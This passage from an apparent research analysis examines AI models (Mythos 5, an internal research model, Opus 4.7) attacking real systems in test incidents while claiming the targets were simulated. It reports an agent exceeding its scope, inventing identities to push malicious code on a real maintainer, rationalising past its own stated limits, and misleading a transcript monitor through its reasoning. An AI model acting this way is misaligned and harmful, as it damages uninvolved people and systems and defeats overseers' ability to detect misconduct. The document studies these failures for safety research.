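These results count against a sincere mistake, because we would expect a sincerely mistaken model's words and actions to change together. They don't rule it out, because "might be real" can mean a 2% chance or a 60% one, and a mistaken model could have become more doubtful without becoming doubtful enough to stop. But a model that minded the harm would stop even if the chance of a real target were quite low. In one conversation, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Going ahead at 5% makes sense only if harming a real target is less than 19 times as bad as the step is good. When the questioner pointed out that the model had said it would not take this step against a real target, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less and called the 5% "a lazy hedge".

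In 56% of the cases where the model admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it answered that it was certain everything was simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%. An agent that cared little about harm could have kept its estimate and defended the risk. We would expect a model whose goal distorts its beliefs to change the estimate to suit the action, but a model that only wanted to sound consistent to the questioner might do the same.

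When a line in the latest output stated unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the software by the original route. In 22% of these runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish it. This behaviour fits a model that was mistaken until it read that line, one that has a weak concern for harm, one that could no longer find an excuse to publish, or one that decided the original route was useless for its task.

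Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident in isolation. The copies rated 79% of the outputs as likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated only 1% of them that way. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, so inability is unlikely to explain why it rarely did so during the incident.

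The comparison is less decisive about whether the model made a sincere mistake or its goal distorted its belief. The fresh copies lacked the earlier context, which included a false statement from the testers that the model had no internet access. An honest agent that trusted this statement would also read ambiguous outputs differently from a copy that had never seen it. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the researchers asked the copies to judge each output, whereas the original model's comments were unprompted. A cleaner test would give the fresh copy the same background information but no task to finish.

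The timing is harder to explain as a sincere mistake. When the researchers paused the transcript shortly after the model committed to its plan and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it answered that they might about 88% of the time. By the time it published the software, the figure was near zero, although many more signs that the systems were real had appeared in between. Misleading instructions at the start can't account for this fall, because they were present throughout. The figure jumped to about 40% after a summary replaced the model's full context for the second time, which suggests that the accumulated text had been sustaining the denial.

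Some of this may come from a tendency to continue whatever the model has been doing and to describe its situation accordingly. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. An agent with this tendency would behave much as Mythos 5 did, even without a strong goal.

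The model also admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note that no operator would read (27%, against 13%). The direction of this difference suggests that it otherwise held back some doubts. It admitted possible harm slightly less often just after dangerous actions (13%) than just after harmless ones (17%), but this difference is too small to be strong evidence.

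### What interpretability added

Anthropic used two tools to check whether the model's internal state matched its words. One measures how strongly the network's internal activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. It found activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The other translates internal activity into a short description in ordinary language. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions whose reasoning referred to a simulation, the description indicated that something was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did.

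The second tool also gave stable signs of rationalisation in 103 (4%) of the 2,430 answers where Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. In one case, it described the model as "building a justification for continuing". That description may only summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument that would let it continue. The tool's output can also include fabrications. Anthropic considers these findings inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

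Mythos 5's written reasoning misled an AI system that Anthropic uses to review transcripts. This monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led it to classify them as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. It had treated the model's belief as independent evidence about the goal, even though the belief may have come from the goal.

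### The internal research model and Opus 4.7

A second model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, lost access to its assigned target partway through its test. It spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It attacked neighbouring systems until it recognised the name of a real company, then declared that company out of scope and stopped.

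The model seems to have made a sincere mistake and then corrected it, but the correction was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, it would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. If the chances were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

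But the belief clearly mattered. The model never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. It always backed off when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, compared with 14% of runs with a neutral opening. Little concern for harm does not explain that contrast well. The model's reading of the evidence was also biased. It treated 31% of what it found during its investigation as signs of a real system, while a separate copy treated 66% of the same material that way. When questioned, the model always admitted at least some bias.

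In 225 of 300 answers, this model wrote that it would not proceed if it knew its target was real. In 210 of those 225, it proceeded anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plan. The interpretability tool showed stable signs of rationalisation in ten of the 210, and no reliable sign of it in answers where the model acknowledged that the target was real and stopped.

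Claude Opus 4.7 had a different belief at issue. It attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its test, and its reasoning said plainly that the website and its users were real. It assumed that the company had agreed to take part. The rate at which it acted against the company's systems depended on what the researchers added to the transcript:

| Addition | Only read data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past security |
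|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% |
| Record showing an established business | 50% | 17% |
| Notice that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| Message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

A tester who had varied only the signs that the situation was real would have concluded that Opus 4.7 didn't care whom it harmed. Varying the signs that it lacked authorisation shows that it was acting, at least partly, on a false belief that it had permission. A sincere mistake is therefore more plausible here than for Mythos 5, but the mistake would not be innocent. In reruns, the model's reasoning questioned ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time. Yet when asked who had authorised the attack and whether the permission covered a real company's live systems, it always conceded that it had no permission. One way Bénabou and Tirole's agents protect a belief is by not asking a question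 whose answer would end the task.

### The UK institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026, during tests in which it had deliberately given the models internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. In August AISI described the evidence about what the agent had believed as a "mixed picture".

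Two follow-ups appeared on 23 October. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic found unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the company judged the model's conduct severe because it had used fake identities to submit the code.

AISI's own follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), contains the more informative experiment. When Mythos 5's context fills up, it reads a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulated setting or asked it about its situation. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack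 would harm a real person and was out of scope. When left to continue with all 16, it still carried on with the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs.

This looks like an accurate belief with little concern for harm, but asking the question may have changed the belief. A model that never considers whether its target is real while it is working may still answer correctly when asked. Across the models tested, the models mentioned harm to real people or systems in their reasoning in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

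The gap also depends on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

Facts about the maintainer had no effect on Mythos 5, but when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The model may give little weight to harm and a lot to explicit orders, or an order may be harder to explain away than a fact.

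Oddly, 16 clarifications failed here, although a single line was enough in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic's line was in the most recent output, and the model had not yet committed to its plan. AISI's clarifications were in a long summary that the model read when it was about to submit the code. The effect of Anthropic's reminders faded, which suggests that this difference in position matters, although the two scenarios also differ in other ways.

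Järviniemi and colleagues' main evidence for motivated reasoning comes from the arguments the models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The researchers listed 15 types of argument they considered clearly invalid. For example, in 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated an instruction file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the testers had invented the maintainer, though many human programmers have such files. Every invalid argument favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability does not explain them.

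One-sided arguments show that a model reached its conclusion before its reasons, but not where the conclusion came from. A model that had sincerely accepted a false premise might defend it just as badly, and the models that most often concluded the maintainer was simulated would supply the most arguments for it. Mythos 5 gave this answer more often as the task went on, without evidence to support the change, which is a stronger sign that the goal influenced the belief.

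A belief distorted by a goal can also become sincere. The summaries that Mythos 5 originally wrote for itself described real people as "personas". When its context filled up, it would then have read this convenient conclusion as established fact, without much of the evidence against it. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such wording with neutral descriptions before their experiments, and the attacks continued, so inherited labels explain the attacks only in part, at most.

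### Newer models in simulated replications

Both organisations then built simulated versions of the incidents to see how other models would behave:

| Model | Took at least one severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic's figures come from 150 runs and count a wider range of conduct, such as faking an identity or deceiving someone. They are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because the AI system that simulated the outside world was trying to provoke misconduct.

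In Anthropic's replication, Mythos 5 never did severe harm while stating that both the infrastructure and the people were real. The newer models also did severe harm only when they said the situation was simulated. These results fit both a sincere agent, which attacks because it thinks the target is fake, and a motivated one, which decides the target is fake because it wants to attack. The models were right that the situation was simulated, so the replication can't show how they would treat a real target that they had reason to recognise as real.

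The newer models' better record also has two possible explanations. They may have acquired better goals, or they may have behaved well because they believed someone was testing their goals. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later Claude models did so much more often.

### Where the distortion could come from

Training could produce either kind of false belief. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards thinking they are in one when unsure. That would be a sincere mistake learned from experience. Järviniemi and colleagues instead suspect that reward shaped the reasoning itself, because training favoured models whose conclusions depend partly on whether acting on them would get the task done.

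Anthropic's records give the second idea mixed support. Anthropic found mild cases of biased reasoning, in which a model recognised a rule and argued its way around it, in 2% to 4% of training episodes. The rate should have risen over training if training rewarded the habit, but it did not. Separately, the researchers continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with more environments that teach appropriate limits, for instance by setting an impossible task and rewarding the model for accepting that it can't be done. The model's average bias score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, on a scale where 10 is the most severe. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same half-trained version, scored 4.1.

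We would expect this if pressure to finish was distorting the models' beliefs, but the extra training could also have made the model more careful about harm. A more direct test would change what the agent has to gain while keeping the evidence the same. Anthropic came close to doing this with its internal research model. When the researchers told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every run within four turns of losing its target. From the point where it had been considering whether its surroundings were real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of runs. In a fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it from leaving, and it went on to attack outside systems.

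A model may leave a task because it can do so without penalty, so its leaving does not by itself show what it believed. To find out, a tester could restart the same transcript with and without the exit, and ask the model each time how likely it is that the systems are real. A sincerely mistaken model would give the same answer both times, and so would an honest model that knew the truth and cared little. If the estimate was higher with the exit, the model's wish to finish had probably been lowering it, unless the model took the offer of an exit as a hint about its surroundings.
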